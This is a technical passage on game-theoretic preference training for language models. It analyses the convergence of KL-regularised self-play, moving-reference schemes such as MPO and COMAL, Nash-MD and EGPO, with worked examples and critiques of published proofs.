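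This limit does not apply directly to preference training, because one developer runs both players and can hold the policy fixed, see both responses, and collect as many comparisons as the budget allows before the next update. But noise remains a problem. On the cycle with τ = 0.1 and η = 0.4, if each response's win rate comes from a single comparison at each step, the log-probabilities keep fluctuating by roughly 0.6 nats around the equilibrium, enough to nearly double or halve a response's probability. Reducing these fluctuations takes more comparisons per step or smaller steps.

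### What changes when the payoffs are preferences

Preference games are easier than poker in one respect. If a whole response counts as a single action, there is one decision per prompt and the theorem for single-move games applies directly. But language models write one token at a time, and Wang and colleagues treat each token as an action whose reward is the final preference probability. The two views match exactly only if the value of a token includes the penalties on later tokens, as in the multi-turn method of Shani and colleagues. Updating each token on its win rate alone would be closer to the move-by-move version, which Sokota and colleagues tested but had no theorem for.

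The symmetry of the preference game also helps, because one model in self-play is enough. Poker players in different seats need different strategies, so the theorem covers a pair of policies that update together.

The theorem's limit on the step size, its rate, and its bound on the initial divergence of a run that starts at μ do not depend on the number of responses, but a large number causes problems in practice. The uniform magnet is a sensible choice for a nine-cell board but unusable for text, as the gibberish example showed. Estimating payoffs by dividing by the probability of the sampled move works with nine moves but fails for text. A response with probability e^−200 would almost never appear, and if it did, its estimate would be multiplied by e^200. Preference methods instead train a network on sampled responses and rely on it to generalize to the rest.

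The rules of poker determine every payoff exactly, but a preference game gets its payoffs from a preference model, which may violate the proof's assumption that the two payoffs for a pair of responses sum to 1. This happens when the model favours whichever response comes first, unless the developer averages its predictions over both orders.

A valid table can still be wrong, but the magnet limits how far its errors move the regularized equilibrium. Suppose the model's win rates against any policy are off by at most e. Subtracting the equilibrium equations of the true and estimated regularized games, as in the uniqueness proof, leaves only the error term. Pinsker's inequality then implies that the two equilibria differ by at most e/(2τ) in the probability they give to any set of responses. An error of 0.01 moves at most 5% of the probability at τ = 0.1, and at most 50% at τ = 0.01.

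The original game has no such protection. If people prefer response 1 to response 2 by 50.5 to 49.5 and the model reverses this preference, the equilibrium moves from always producing response 1 to always producing response 2. In the regularized game with a uniform magnet and τ = 0.1, the probability of response 1 changes only from 51.2% to 48.8%. The bound is useful only if the model is reasonably accurate on every response, including those that μ almost never produces.

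## Moving the reference policy to reach the true equilibrium

The KL penalty causes no bias when the reference μ is already an equilibrium of the original game, but nobody has such a μ in advance. The regularized equilibrium is closer to the true equilibrium than μ was, though, so it makes a better reference, which suggests two nested loops:

- **Inner loop.** Hold μ fixed and run a method that converges in the last iterate until the policy reaches the regularized equilibrium.
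- **Outer loop.** Make that policy the new μ and start the inner loop again.

The regularization strength τ can stay fixed throughout. As the outer loop converges, each solution lies closer to its reference, so the penalty shrinks to zero.

### Why every solve brings the policy closer

Let μ be the current reference and π the equilibrium of the regularized game around it. In logarithms, the equilibrium equation is

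log(π(y)/μ(y)) = w(y)/τ + constant,

where w(y) is the win rate of y against π itself. Take any equilibrium π* of the original game, multiply both sides by π*(y) − π(y), and sum over y. The constant drops out. The left side becomes KL(π*‖μ) − KL(π*‖π) − KL(π‖μ), and rearranging gives

KL(π*‖π) = KL(π*‖μ) − KL(π‖μ) − (1/τ)(win rate of π* against π − 1/2).

An equilibrium policy wins at least half the time against any opponent, so the last term never increases the KL divergence. If π* gives every response positive probability, that term is zero, and each solve lowers the KL divergence by exactly KL(new policy‖old policy). Each solve is the ideal step that extragradient approximates, with step size 1/τ.

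Convergence follows when π* uses every response. The KL divergence from π* cannot fall below zero, so its total decrease cannot exceed its starting value, and KL(new policy‖old policy) must shrink to zero. The divergence also never rises above its starting value, which keeps every response's probability above some fixed minimum. The policies must therefore come arbitrarily close, infinitely often, to some policy p that also uses every response. Since the changes shrink to zero, another solve would leave p unchanged. So p(y) is proportional to p(y) exp(w(y)/τ), where w(y) is the win rate of y against p. This requires all the win rates to be equal, which makes p an equilibrium. Because p uses every response, the same argument applies with p in place of π*. The divergence from p never rises and comes arbitrarily close to zero, so it tends to zero, and the last policy converges to p.

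Plain mirror descent differs in one respect. It uses the win rates against the old policy μ, while the exact solve uses those against the new policy π. The same algebra for a plain step of size η gives

KL(π*‖π) = KL(π*‖μ) − KL(π‖μ) + η (win rate of π against μ − 1/2).

The last term measures how much the new policy improves on the old one. A plain step always improves by at least enough to cancel the KL term, so the divergence from π* never falls. In an exact solve, the new policy plays against itself, so the gain is zero.

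The table compares exact solves at τ = 0.1 with plain steps at the matching step size, η = 10, on the three-response cycle. Both start at (0.5, 0.25, 0.25), where the KL divergence from equilibrium is 0.057 and the gap is 0.25.

| Round | Exact solve | KL | Gap | Plain step | KL | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.350, 0.284, 0.366) | 0.0059 | 0.07 | (0.346, 0.050, 0.604) | 0.42 | 0.30 |
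| 2 | (0.320, 0.330, 0.349) | 0.0006 | 0.03 | (0.008, 0.063, 0.930) | 1.48 | 0.92 |
| 3 | (0.329, 0.338, 0.333) | 0.00007 | 0.005 | (0.000, 0.900, 0.100) | 3.43 | 0.80 |

Near this equilibrium, an exact solve reduces the KL divergence by a factor of about 1 + 1/(12τ²), which is 9.3 at τ = 0.1. A plain step of the same size increases it by the same factor.

### Regularized Nash dynamics, from poker to Stratego

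Perolat, Munos and colleagues proposed the two loops in *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games*. Their inner loop is the replicator equation with the KL penalty added to the rewards, and the first reference is uniform. They proved that the outer loop converges when every equilibrium is interior, meaning that it gives every move positive probability, and conjectured that it also converges in other games.

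In games with several moves, the penalty can be defined in two ways. One version divides the penalty at each decision by the probability that the opponent's play and chance lead there. The divergence then decays exponentially, but dividing by small probabilities causes problems when the rewards come from sampled play. The other version omits the division and still converges, but at a rate that also depends on how rarely the opponent's play reaches the least-visited decision.

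In an experiment with neural networks, Perolat and colleagues changed the reference every 75,000 steps and blended the old reference into the new one over the first half of each period. Training converged even with a very strong penalty. They see this as a practical advantage because the developer doesn't have to choose τ carefully.

The best-known application is DeepNash, a program for Stratego, a board game in which each player hides the ranks of their pieces. Perolat, De Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, trained it from scratch by self-play, and it reached human expert level without search during play. Its learning rule, regularized Nash dynamics (R-NaD), adds the penalty to the rewards, runs replicator dynamics to a fixed point, makes that point the new reference, and repeats.

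The evidence that DeepNash approaches an equilibrium is empirical. Its expert-level play in Stratego shows that the method works well, but the game is far too large for anyone to compute an exact best reply and so measure how far the policy is from equilibrium. In the smaller games where Rudolph and colleagues could compute exploitability exactly, R-NaD did not beat a well-tuned PPO.

### A rate, but not for KL

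The proof above gives no convergence rate. Abe, Ariu and colleagues (2023) were the first to prove one for a moving reference, which they call the slingshot strategy, in *Adaptively Perturbed Mirror Descent for Learning in Games*. They replace the reference with the current policy at fixed intervals and keep the penalty's strength constant. Their rates hold when both the penalty and the term that keeps steps small are squared Euclidean distances, Σ (π(y) − μ(y))², up to a factor.

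With exact payoffs, the gap of the last policy after T steps is of order log T / √T. Because the inner loop converges linearly, about log T steps between changes of the reference policy are enough. T steps therefore allow about T / log T changes, and the gap falls like 1 over the square root of the number of changes.

With noisy payoffs, convergence slows to a rate of log T / T^(1/10). Ignoring the logarithm, halving the gap then takes about 1,000 times as many steps, compared with four times as many without noise. Each inner loop also has to run longer to average out the noise. With the constants set to 1, the algorithm replaces the reference only about 16 times in a million steps, or about once every 63,000 steps.

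For KL and similar penalties, Abe and colleagues prove only that the references eventually converge to an equilibrium, assuming each inner problem is solved exactly. Unlike the result of Perolat and colleagues, their theorem does not require an interior equilibrium.

The missing rate for KL reflects a real difficulty. Unrolling the outer loop gives

π_K(y) ∝ μ_0(y) exp((w_1(y) + … + w_K(y))/τ),

where w_k holds the win rates against the k-th solution. This is a running total of past win rates, like the one that delays optimistic multiplicative weights. The penalty does make the inner loop forget old win rates, but each change of reference stores their accumulated effect in the new μ.

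The game on which the optimistic update failed shows the consequence. Response 1 always beats 2, response 2 always beats 3, and response 3 beats 1 only 51% of the time. With a uniform first reference and exact solves at τ = 0.1, the gap falls from 0.33 to about 0.01 by the second solve and stays near that level until the tenth. Meanwhile, response 2 becomes very rare, and response 3 slowly overtakes response 1. By the seventeenth solve, response 3 has 64% of the probability, response 2 has not yet recovered, and the gap has risen to 0.29.

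The KL divergence from equilibrium falls at each of these solves, as the proof requires, but slowly. At the sixteenth solve, KL(new policy‖old policy) is about 0.002, while the gap is 0.27. A small KL step does not imply a small gap, because a rare response can have a large advantage and still add almost nothing to the KL divergence. With squared distances, a small step does imply a small gap, and the rate depends on that implication.

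Abe and colleagues also compared the variants in simulations of three-player games in which every pair plays a two-player zero-sum game. They used a biased rock-paper-scissors and random games with 10 or 50 actions per player, with 100 random instances of each. Every variant of the moving reference beat both plain and optimistic multiplicative weights, with and without noise. The squared-distance version was the fastest with exact payoffs, but it is hard to use with language models because it requires the same projection onto valid distributions that ruled out optimistic gradient methods.

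### What the theorems for preference games cover

Wang and colleagues brought the scheme to preference games in Magnetic Preference Optimization (MPO), with magnetic mirror descent as the inner loop. Their theory has three main parts:

- **Lemma 3.3.** Start from a reference that gives every response some probability, and solve the regularized games exactly. Each solution is then strictly closer, in KL divergence, to the set of true equilibria than the one before, unless that one was already a true equilibrium.
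- **Theorem 3.4.** The sequence of exact solutions therefore converges to an equilibrium of the original game.
- **Theorem 3.7.** The same holds when the reference changes after every T_k inner steps instead of after an exact solve.

The linear rate that Wang and colleagues advertise applies to the inner loop, which runs magnetic mirror descent. For the outer loop they prove convergence without a rate, and Zhou and colleagues accordingly list MPO's convergence to the original equilibrium as "Asymptotically". An appendix to the MPO paper derives a gap of order 1/√N after N changes of reference, but the derivation uses a squared distance and assumes a smoothness condition violated by the entropy that generates the KL divergence.

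The proofs of Lemma 3.3 and Theorem 3.4 need some repair. The proof of the lemma differentiates KL(μ‖π), but the game penalizes KL(π‖μ). The lemma is still true because it follows directly from the first identity in this section. The proof of the theorem needs a strict decrease even at policies that give some responses zero probability, and the decrease can fail to be strict at those policies. Suppose that responses 1 and 2 tie, 1 always beats 3, and 3 always beats 2. The policy (0.2, 0.8, 0) loses to response 3 80% of the time, yet a solve leaves it unchanged, because responses 1 and 2 tie and response 3 stays at zero probability. A run that starts with positive probability on all three responses cannot settle there, since response 3 gains probability at every solve nearby. The theorem of Abe and colleagues covers such games.

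Theorem 3.7 matters most in practice, because no real run solves the inner game exactly. But Wang and colleagues prove it by letting T_k go to infinity, where the inner game is solved exactly, so it gives no guarantee for any particular T_k. If the reference changes too often, the policy can move away from the equilibrium. With T_k = 1, the policy always starts from its own reference, where the penalty has no slope, so the update is a plain mirror descent step. Take the three-response cycle with τ = 0.1 and η = 0.4, the largest step that the theorem on magnetic mirror descent allows for preferences. A run near the equilibrium spirals outward if the reference changes every nine steps or fewer, and inward if it changes every ten or more.

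*COMAL* (Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues, 2024) analyses the same two loops for language models. It proves that the last policy converges to a true equilibrium, also without a rate, if some equilibrium gives positive probability to every response the initial model can produce. For text, this condition again requires an equilibrium that sometimes produces gibberish. The KL divergence falls at every solve for any positive τ, so a developer can change τ between rounds and never has to shrink it. For the inner loop, the paper proves a linear rate for ordinary mirror descent on the regularized game when η is at most τ/(τ² + 0.5).

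### MPO's algorithm takes the plain step

The practical version of MPO departs from this theory by using one frozen copy of the model as both opponent and reference, and this difference matters more than the number of inner steps. At each iteration, Algorithm 1 samples one response from the current policy and one from the frozen copy, rewards the first according to the preference model, and penalizes KL divergence from the copy. Every T_k iterations, the current policy replaces the copy, so the opponent and the reference change together.

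Between replacements the opponent never moves. The win rate of each response against it, w_μ(y), is then a fixed number, like a reward in RLHF, and no game remains to be solved. The policy that maximizes Σ π(y) w_μ(y) − τ KL(π‖μ) is

π_next(y) ∝ μ(y) exp(w_μ(y)/τ).

This is plain mirror descent with step size 1/τ. The inner loop finds the regularized best reply to the old policy, not the regularized equilibrium in Lemma 3.3 and Theorem 3.4.

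Stopping the inner loop early does not change the conclusion. With a frozen opponent and exact tabular updates, j inner steps of size η give

μ(y) exp(s w_μ(y)), where s = (1 − (1 + ητ)^(−j))/τ,

which is a plain step of a smaller size s. So if the equilibrium mixes all the responses, every round raises the KL divergence from it, however long the round lasts, and the policy follows the outward spiral of plain self-play. The "Plain step" columns in the table above are what three complete rounds of Algorithm 1 would do on the cycle at τ = 0.1.

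Wang and colleagues set τ to 0.2 and 0.3, which gives full step sizes of 5 and 3.3. Near the equilibrium of the three-response cycle, a complete round multiplies the KL divergence by about 3.1 or 1.9 when the wins are certain, but by only about 1.02 or 1.01 when each response beats the next 55 to 45. With certain wins, one lap around the cycle takes six to eight rounds, but their runs last only three or four. Each model in such a run would beat its predecessor, as plain steps always do, so the reported round-by-round gains cannot be used to distinguish the two-loop scheme from plain self-play.

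The effective step may be even larger. As written, Algorithm 1 credits every token with the full preference probability and adds the credits of all later tokens, discounted by 5% per token in the safety experiments. This would multiply the payoff by up to 20, so the effective τ would be closer to 0.01 than to 0.2.

None of this is a problem if a single score describes people's preferences, because plain self-play then converges at any step size. That may be nearly true of safety, which the first MPO experiments studied and which Wang and colleagues describe as a single, well-defined dimension. But they motivate the method with cyclic preferences, for which the algorithm loses its guarantee.

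Freezing only the reference and letting the current policy play against itself fixes this problem. Wang and colleagues say they replace the reference and the opponent together to save memory, since training then holds only one extra model. But freezing the reference alone also takes only one extra model, because the current policy generates the opponent's responses. The practical version of COMAL uses INPO to solve each inner game, so the opponent changes at every iteration and the reference changes only between games.

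### Shrinking the penalty instead

An older way to reach the original equilibrium is to keep the reference fixed and let τ fall to zero, which also brings the bound on the bias to zero. But a weaker penalty requires smaller steps, and Abe and colleagues give this as their reason for keeping the strength constant. They add that the conditions on how fast τ and the step size must shrink are complicated and that most earlier results are only asymptotic.

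Magnetic mirror descent can fail to reach the equilibrium if τ falls too quickly. The step size must stay proportional to τ, so each step shrinks the error by a fraction proportional to τ². If τ falls like 1/√t, as in the experiments of Sokota and colleagues, the sum of these fractions grows like log t, and the error keeps shrinking as a power of t. If τ falls like 1/t, the sum is finite, so the policy stops approaching the equilibrium and may keep circling it at a fixed distance.

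In Leduc poker, Perolat and colleagues decayed the regularization strength exponentially from 1 to a chosen floor. With the best floor, 0.05, the two players could gain a total of 0.10 by switching to best responses, compared with 0.12 for NFSP. Training sometimes diverged when the floor was low.

Moving the reference can shift the policy as far as a small τ would. In the earlier game with two responses, where the better one wins 60% of the time, each exact solve adds 0.1/τ to the log-odds of the better response, so K solves at strength τ have the same effect as one solve at τ/K. If the first reference gives the better response a probability of e^−200, 200 solves at τ = 0.1 make the two responses equally likely, and so does one solve at τ = 0.0005. At the largest step size in the theorem on magnetic mirror descent, cutting the inner error a hundredfold takes about 120 steps per solve at τ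 = 0.1, or 23,000 steps for all 200 solves, compared with about 4.6 million steps for the single solve at τ = 0.0005. Much larger steps also work in this game, which has no cycles, but they may not work in a game with cycles.

Either way, the policy is eventually no longer held close to the original model. In the earlier example of the overrated response B, one solve at τ = 0.1 raises B's probability to only 5%. If the solution becomes the new reference and the preference model stays the same, the second solve raises B to 75% and the third to over 99%.

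## Where neural-network training departs from the proofs

The proofs of last-iterate convergence apply to a policy that has a separate adjustable number for every response and is updated exactly, using exact win rates. Training a language model differs on each of these points and several others.

| The proofs assume | Language-model training has |
|---|---|
| A separate parameter for every response | Weights that all responses share |
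| Exact win rates | A few sampled comparisons |
| A step size below a known limit | A learning rate that does not translate into a step size |
| An exact solution of every update | One or more gradient steps toward it |
| Uniformly sampled responses (EGPO) | Responses sampled from the model itself |
| A mixture of two models over whole responses (Nash-MD) | A mixture over one token at a time |
| From dozens to billions of updates | Sometimes only three rounds |

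Some of these differences matter less than you would expect from the published bounds, which are loose. Weight sharing is the most serious difference, because a model with shared weights may have no equilibrium to converge to.

### Shared weights

In the tabular game, each player's payoff is concave in that player's own probabilities. The minimax theorem and the convergence proofs depend on this concavity. A network's probabilities are a complicated function of its weights, so the payoff is not concave in the weights. The network may also be unable to produce the equilibrium policy.

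Suppose a model has a single weight, and changing it moves the policy for the three-response cycle around a closed loop that surrounds (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). Suppose also that every policy on the loop has the same KL divergence from a uniform reference, so the two players' penalties cancel. Each policy on the loop loses more than half the time to some other policy on it. No policy on the loop is therefore an equilibrium for any τ, and self-play circles the loop forever. An equilibrium would exist if each player could mix several settings of the weight, but using it would again mean deploying a mixture of models.

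Zhou and colleagues name log-linear policies as a natural next step for their theory. In such a policy, log(π(y)/μ(y)) is a weighted sum of features of the response y plus a constant, and training adjusts only the weights. The tabular proofs apply unchanged if, for any fixed y', the probability that people prefer y to y' is linear in the features of y. The win rates against any policy are then linear in the features too, so adding η times the win rates to the log-probabilities gives another log-linear policy. For other preference tables, the exact update usually falls outside this class, and training has to use a nearby policy instead.

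Researchers call a game hidden-convex if it has the usual convex structure in the policies but not in the weights. To prove convergence in such a game, one needs an assumption that links the two, so that the gradient in the weights is large whenever the policy is far from optimal. Tiapkin and colleagues do this for self-play policy gradient, in which a network plays a frozen copy of itself and moves its weights along the gradient of its own regularized payoff. Their main assumption is a Polyak-Łojasiewicz inequality,

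(length of the gradient)² + e ≥ 2m × suboptimality.

With exact gradients, the suboptimality shrinks by a constant factor per step until it reaches a floor of order e/m. Here the suboptimality is how far the policy's worst payoff in the regularized game falls below 1/2, m is a positive constant, and e accounts for what the network cannot represent.

The proof also requires τm ≥ G², where G bounds how fast the probabilities change as the weights change. This condition is restrictive even for a tabular policy. Take a game with n responses whose regularized equilibrium is uniform. Near the equilibrium, the inequality can hold only if m is at most τ/n, while G is at least 0.7, the value for two responses that share all the probability equally. So τ must be at least √(n/2), which is 1.2 for the three-response cycle and about 700 for a million responses. At τ = 1.2, the win rates can change the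 odds between two responses by at most a factor of 2.3, so the policy can improve only a little on μ.

Tiapkin and colleagues leave open whether the condition is an artifact of their proof. They note that magnetic mirror descent needs no such condition when the problem is convex, but also that the suboptimality did not always fall steadily in their simulations with a small τ. A tabular policy does not need the condition, at least near the equilibrium, where linearizing the update shows that small enough steps approach the regularized equilibrium for every positive τ.

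Adding an outer loop that also penalizes distance from the previous outer policy removes the condition. But Nash Prox, the version for language models, replaces the previous outer policy with a moving average of the weights, so the anchor changes at every step instead of staying fixed during the inner loop. The proof covers the version with a fixed anchor.

Work on constrained problems suggests what kind of convergence guarantee is possible for networks. In *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026), the policy plays against multipliers that enforce constraints such as safety, instead of against another policy. When the network cannot match the exact optimistic update, the last iterate still approaches the solution at a geometric rate, but only to within a distance that depends on the approximation and sampling errors.

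The number of samples needed also grows quickly as the target error shrinks. For constrained decision problems, *Last-Iterate Convergence of General Parameterized Policies in Constrained MDPs* guarantees last-iterate accuracy ε with order 1/ε⁴ samples if the policy class is expressive enough. Tiapkin and colleagues get the same order for preference games with many prompts, compared with 1/ε² for a tabular policy and a single prompt. At 1/ε⁴, halving the error takes sixteen times as many comparisons.

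### Sampled comparisons

EGPO's theorem covers noisy win rates explicitly. If each estimated win rate has an independent error with mean zero and size σ², the bound on the final KL divergence gains the term

4σ² log(3n)/τ,

where n is the number of responses. An estimate from a single yes-or-no comparison has σ² = 1/4, so the term becomes log(3n)/τ. For responses of 100 tokens over a vocabulary of 50,000, log(3n) is about 1,083, and at τ = 0.1 the term is over 10,000 nats. A model that starts at μ is at most 5 nats from the regularized equilibrium before any training, so the bound is useless here. Bringing the term down to 0.1 would take about 108,000 comparisons for every possible response, each time the algorithm measures the win rates.

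Some of this comes from the proof. The noise enters because the trial step and the real step use separate noisy measurements. The proof multiplies η, the largest difference between the two sets of errors, and the distance between the trial policy and the next policy. It then bounds this product by η times the squared error plus η times the KL divergence between the two policies. Bounding it by η² times the squared error plus half of that KL divergence works too, because the proof has a larger negative multiple of the same divergence to absorb it. With the sharper constants from the extragradient analysis, the noise term becomes

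8ησ² log(3n)/τ, for η ≤ 1 and τ ≤ 1/2.

This version shrinks with the step size because smaller steps average the errors over time. With τ = 0.1 and the same responses, a step size of about 0.0000023 guarantees a KL divergence of 0.1 after 20 million steps. This is still far from practical, but smaller steps can now reduce the error, as can more data per step.

Tiapkin and colleagues run into the same problem. They measure progress against a best reply that moves whenever the policy moves, which leaves a noise term proportional to the step size instead of its square. To compensate, they increase the batch of comparisons in proportion to the number of steps. They point out that EGPO's published analysis implicitly needs growing batches too. This is true of the published bound, because only a smaller σ² can reduce its noise term. The rearranged bound removes this need for tabular EGPO, but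 no comparable result is available for shared weights. Zhou and colleagues keep the batch size at 64 in their language-model experiments.

The noise model is harder to fix. It assumes an independent error for every response, which implies at least one comparison for every possible text. In actual training, each prompt gets a few comparisons and the network generalizes from them to all other responses, so its errors are far from independent. If the sampled comparisons happen to favour long answers, the network may raise the probability of thousands of long answers at once.

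### The step size

EGPO's published limit on the step size, η ≤ 1/(τ + 2n + 1), shrinks as the number of responses n grows, but by the extragradient analysis, η ≤ 1/(τ + 1/2) is enough with exact win rates. The n appears because Zhou and colleagues bound the preference matrix by its largest row sum, which can be as large as n. The way they measure changes in a policy requires a bound only on the largest entry, which is at most 1/2 once we subtract 1/2 from every entry.

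Their simulations support the looser limit. In one set of runs with exact updates, 10 responses and τ = 0.1, the theorem allows a step size of at most 0.047, while the looser limit is about 1.7. They used 0.1 and still saw the straight line on a logarithmic scale that linear convergence predicts.

The same row sum also weakens Zhou and colleagues' conversion from KL divergence to duality gap, which contains the term 2n²/τ times the KL divergence. Using the largest entry instead of the row sum replaces 2n²/τ with 1/(2τ), which is four trillion times smaller for n = one million responses.

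The dependence on n in the step size and the gap conversion is loose, so neither is a reason to expect trouble with language models. But language-model training has no setting that corresponds directly to η. Developers choose a learning rate, which determines how far each gradient moves the weights.

### Exact updates and gradient steps

Most algorithms in this field define the next policy as the solution of an optimization problem. When the policy is a table of probabilities, a formula gives the solution, but a neural network has to be trained toward it. SPPO and INPO, for example, stop after limited training, so each round starts from the previous round's approximate solution. The convergence proofs do not account for the resulting errors.

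Zhou and colleagues avoid the inner problem by writing the update as a single gradient step on a known loss, identity preference optimization (IPO). They use an online version, in which some of the responses come from the current model during training. For one example, the calculation goes like this:

1. Draw two responses y and y' uniformly, and one response y'' from the opponent.
2. Have a judge compare y with y'' and y' with y''.
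3. Take log(π(y)/μ(y)) − log(π(y')/μ(y')), which is how much more the policy has raised y than y', relative to the reference.
4. Subtract the difference between the two verdicts divided by τ, and square the result.

With exact win rates instead of verdicts, this loss is zero for every pair if and only if the policy is the regularized best reply to the opponent. When the opponent is the policy itself, a policy that meets this condition is the regularized equilibrium.

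The loss has a simple gradient for a tabular policy. Write θ(y) for the adjustable number, or logit, of response y. Any given response appears in a uniformly drawn pair with probability of about 2/n, and averaging over its partner gives the gradient

(4/n) × (log(π(y)/μ(y)) − w(y)/τ) + constant,

where w(y) is the win rate against the opponent. A gradient step with learning rate ητn/4 therefore subtracts ητ log(π(y)/μ(y)) from each logit and adds η w(y), which is exactly a mirror descent step on the regularized game.

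We can check this on the three-response cycle with a uniform μ, τ = 0.1 and η = 1, starting from (0.5, 0.25, 0.25). The learning rate is 0.1 × 3/4 = 0.075. The gradient step lowers the first logit by 0.046 and the second by 0.102, and raises the third by 0.148. The new policy is (0.481, 0.227, 0.292), which matches one mirror descent step on the regularized game. EGPO uses this new policy as the trial policy, and its real step follows the gradient at the original policy with the trial policy as the opponent.

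Using the current policy as the opponent gives regularized mirror descent, and using the geometric mixture of the current policy and the reference gives Nash-MD. Zhou and colleagues also proved that replacing the win rates with single yes-or-no verdicts leaves the expected gradient unchanged. The noise from these verdicts raises the average loss by an amount that does not depend on the policy.

The equivalence is exact only for a tabular policy. In a network, the loss still gives the correct direction for each logit, but a gradient step on the weights mixes these directions and changes the logit of every response, by amounts that depend on how strongly the weights link the responses. The optimizer distorts the step further. Zhou and colleagues use AdamW, which rescales each weight's gradient by its recent size, with a peak learning rate of 0.0000005 and a cap on the size of the total gradient,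 so we can't read off the value of η that such a run corresponds to.

For a tabular policy, the learning rate at EGPO's published step-size limit is about τ/8, regardless of n. At the looser limit, it grows in proportion to n, because each pair changes only two of the n logits and has to change them a lot. A network avoids this problem because its weights are shared, so each pair changes all the logits a little. Weight sharing breaks the proofs, but training on a few thousand pairs could not work without it.

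Munos and colleagues take a different shortcut with Nash-MD-PG, their version of Nash-MD for language models. Each update samples one response from the current policy and one from the mixture, then moves the weights in the direction that raises the regularized win rate, which they describe as one gradient step on the inner problem. A version closer to the proof would hold the mixture fixed, take steps until the inner problem was solved, and then update the mixture.

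Nash-MD-PG also penalizes the KL divergence from μ, whereas Nash-MD penalizes the divergence from the mixture. For a single step with the mixture frozen, the gradients of the two penalties point in the same direction. The gradient of the divergence from the mixture equals the mixing weight times the gradient of the divergence from μ, because the remaining part has zero gradient at the current policy. If an implementation took several steps before updating the mixture, the two gradients would no longer align.

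### Which responses get sampled

EGPO's loss needs pairs of responses drawn uniformly from all possible responses. For text, nearly every such draw would be gibberish, so Tiapkin and colleagues call the requirement impractical. Zhou and colleagues avoid this problem by approximating uniform sampling over meaningful responses only. They sample from the current model, choosing among the 10 most likely tokens at each position (top-k 10) with temperature 2, which takes the square root of each token's probability and rescales the results to sum to 1.

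Sampling at temperature 2 gives a distribution that is flatter than the model's own but far from uniform. Suppose one token has a probability of 91% and nine others have 1% each. At temperature 2 these become 51% and 5.4%, while uniform sampling would give each token 10%. If every position looked like this, then over 64 tokens, the maximum response length in the experiments, the most likely text would come up about e^144 times as often as the least likely.

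For a tabular policy, every sampling distribution that covers all the responses has the same solution, because the loss with exact win rates is zero for every pair at the regularized equilibrium. But non-uniform sampling makes the logits change at different rates, since a rarely sampled response's logit rarely changes.

The table covers a game with two responses, where the better one starts out rare. It shows how fast the odds of the better response rise under three ways of drawing the pairs, as a fraction of the speed under uniform sampling at the same learning rate.

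| Probability of the better response | Uniform | Current policy | Current policy at temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 36% | 75% |
| 1% | 100% | 4% | 33% |
| 0.01% | 100% | 0.04% | 4% |

Temperature 2 recovers much of the lost speed when the better response is only moderately rare. The column for the current policy describes the usual form of online IPO, in which both responses come from the model. Tiapkin and colleagues show that online IPO's gradients match those of self-play policy gradient, up to scaling and clipping, so their theorem covers online IPO. Policy gradient therefore also slows down when the better response is rare, which helps explain why their threshold on τ depends on the smallest probability in μ.

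Unequal speeds also invalidate part of the tabular proof. The argument that a KL penalty stops the cycling requires the win rates to cancel out, which happens only if every logit responds equally to its win rate. For example, if response 1 always beats 2, 2 beats 3 about 57% of the time, and 3 beats 1 about 64% of the time, the equilibrium is (0.1, 0.2, 0.7). With this equilibrium as the reference policy and temperature-2 sampling, even infinitely small steps spiral away from it if τ is below about 0.0014. Zhou and colleagues train with τ = 0.1, about seventy times higher, so the flaw has no practical effect in this example, but it could matter for methods with much weaker penalties.

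Because sampling is restricted to the top 10 tokens at each position, a response that contains any other token never appears in a training pair. In a table, that response's logit would never change, and the run would reach an equilibrium only among the responses it samples. In a network, training on other responses does change the logit, but no term in the loss controls it. The restriction also leaves at most 10^64 responses of 64 tokens. This lowers EGPO's published noise term for single comparisons to about 1,500 nats at τ = 0.1, which is still far too large to be useful.

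### Mixing whole responses and mixing tokens

Sampling exactly from Nash-MD's geometric mixture is impractical for text. An ordinary average of two models can be sampled by picking one at random to write the whole response, but Munos and colleagues point out that this does not work for a geometric mixture. Nash-MD-PG instead averages the two models' logits at each token, rescales over the vocabulary and samples the next token.

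The two mixtures can differ greatly. At each token, the rescaling divides by a total that equals 1 if the models assign the same next-token probabilities and is smaller if they don't. The probability of a text under the whole-response mixture is proportional to its probability under the token-by-token mixture times the product of these totals. The whole-response mixture therefore gives less probability than the token-by-token mixture to texts along which the models keep disagreeing.

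For example, suppose both models start with A or B with equal probability and agree on everything that follows A. After B, the current policy splits each token 90 to 10 between two words, and the reference splits it 50 to 50. With a mixing weight of 1/8 on the reference, the two words' unnormalized probabilities in the geometric mixture sum to about 0.96 at each token, and the product of these sums over 100 tokens is about 0.014. The whole-response mixture therefore starts with B only 1.4% of the time, while the token-by-token mixture starts with B half the time. Nash-MD's proof uses the whole-response mixture, both as the opponent and as the starting point of each step. Munos and colleagues leave analyzing the difference to future work.

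In the Nash-MD experiments, the mixing weight is also tuned separately from τ, although the algorithm sets it to ητ. The finished models in the pairwise comparisons use τ = 0.008 and mixing weights from 0.125 upward. In the theory, a weight of 0.125 implies a step size of about 16, for which the published theorem bounds the final KL divergence by about 3,900 nats at best. The regularized equilibrium is at most 62.5 nats from μ at that τ, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer the trained model to the initial one.

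A mixture of two models is also easy to implement incorrectly. Zhou and colleagues found that the Nash-MD trainer in version 0.13.0 of TRL, a widely used open-source library for training language models, sampled from the wrong policy when the model used an adapter. They fixed the mistake for their own comparison, but results from earlier runs with that version and an adapter may not reflect Nash-MD-PG as its developers describe it.

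### How many updates a run makes

Methods that solve an inner problem in each round typically run for about three rounds, which is too few to converge even if each solution is exact. In a game where the opponent's policy does not affect how responses compare, an exact round with INPO's published settings (η = 200 and τ = 1/600) removes one third of the remaining distance between the policy's log-probabilities and their final values. After three rounds, about 30% of the original distance would remain.

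Methods that update after every batch make many more updates. Munos and colleagues trained their models for 10,000 steps. At τ = 0.008, the improved Nash-MD bound guarantees a KL divergence of at most about 0.8 nats after 10,000 exact steps, while the published bound guarantees at most 12.5 nats. At τ = 0.1, the value in the EGPO experiments, 22 exact extragradient steps from μ would guarantee at most 0.1 nats. If every gradient step were an exact update, these runs would be long enough.

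A gradient step with a small learning rate is usually only a small fraction of an exact update, so thousands of steps may add up to a few exact updates or to many. A developer can check convergence more directly than by counting steps by using the equilibrium equation, in which the gain in one response's log-odds over another, relative to μ, equals the difference in their win rates divided by τ. The developer samples pairs of responses from the final model, estimates each response's win rate against that model from many comparisons, and checks whether the two sides of the equation match.

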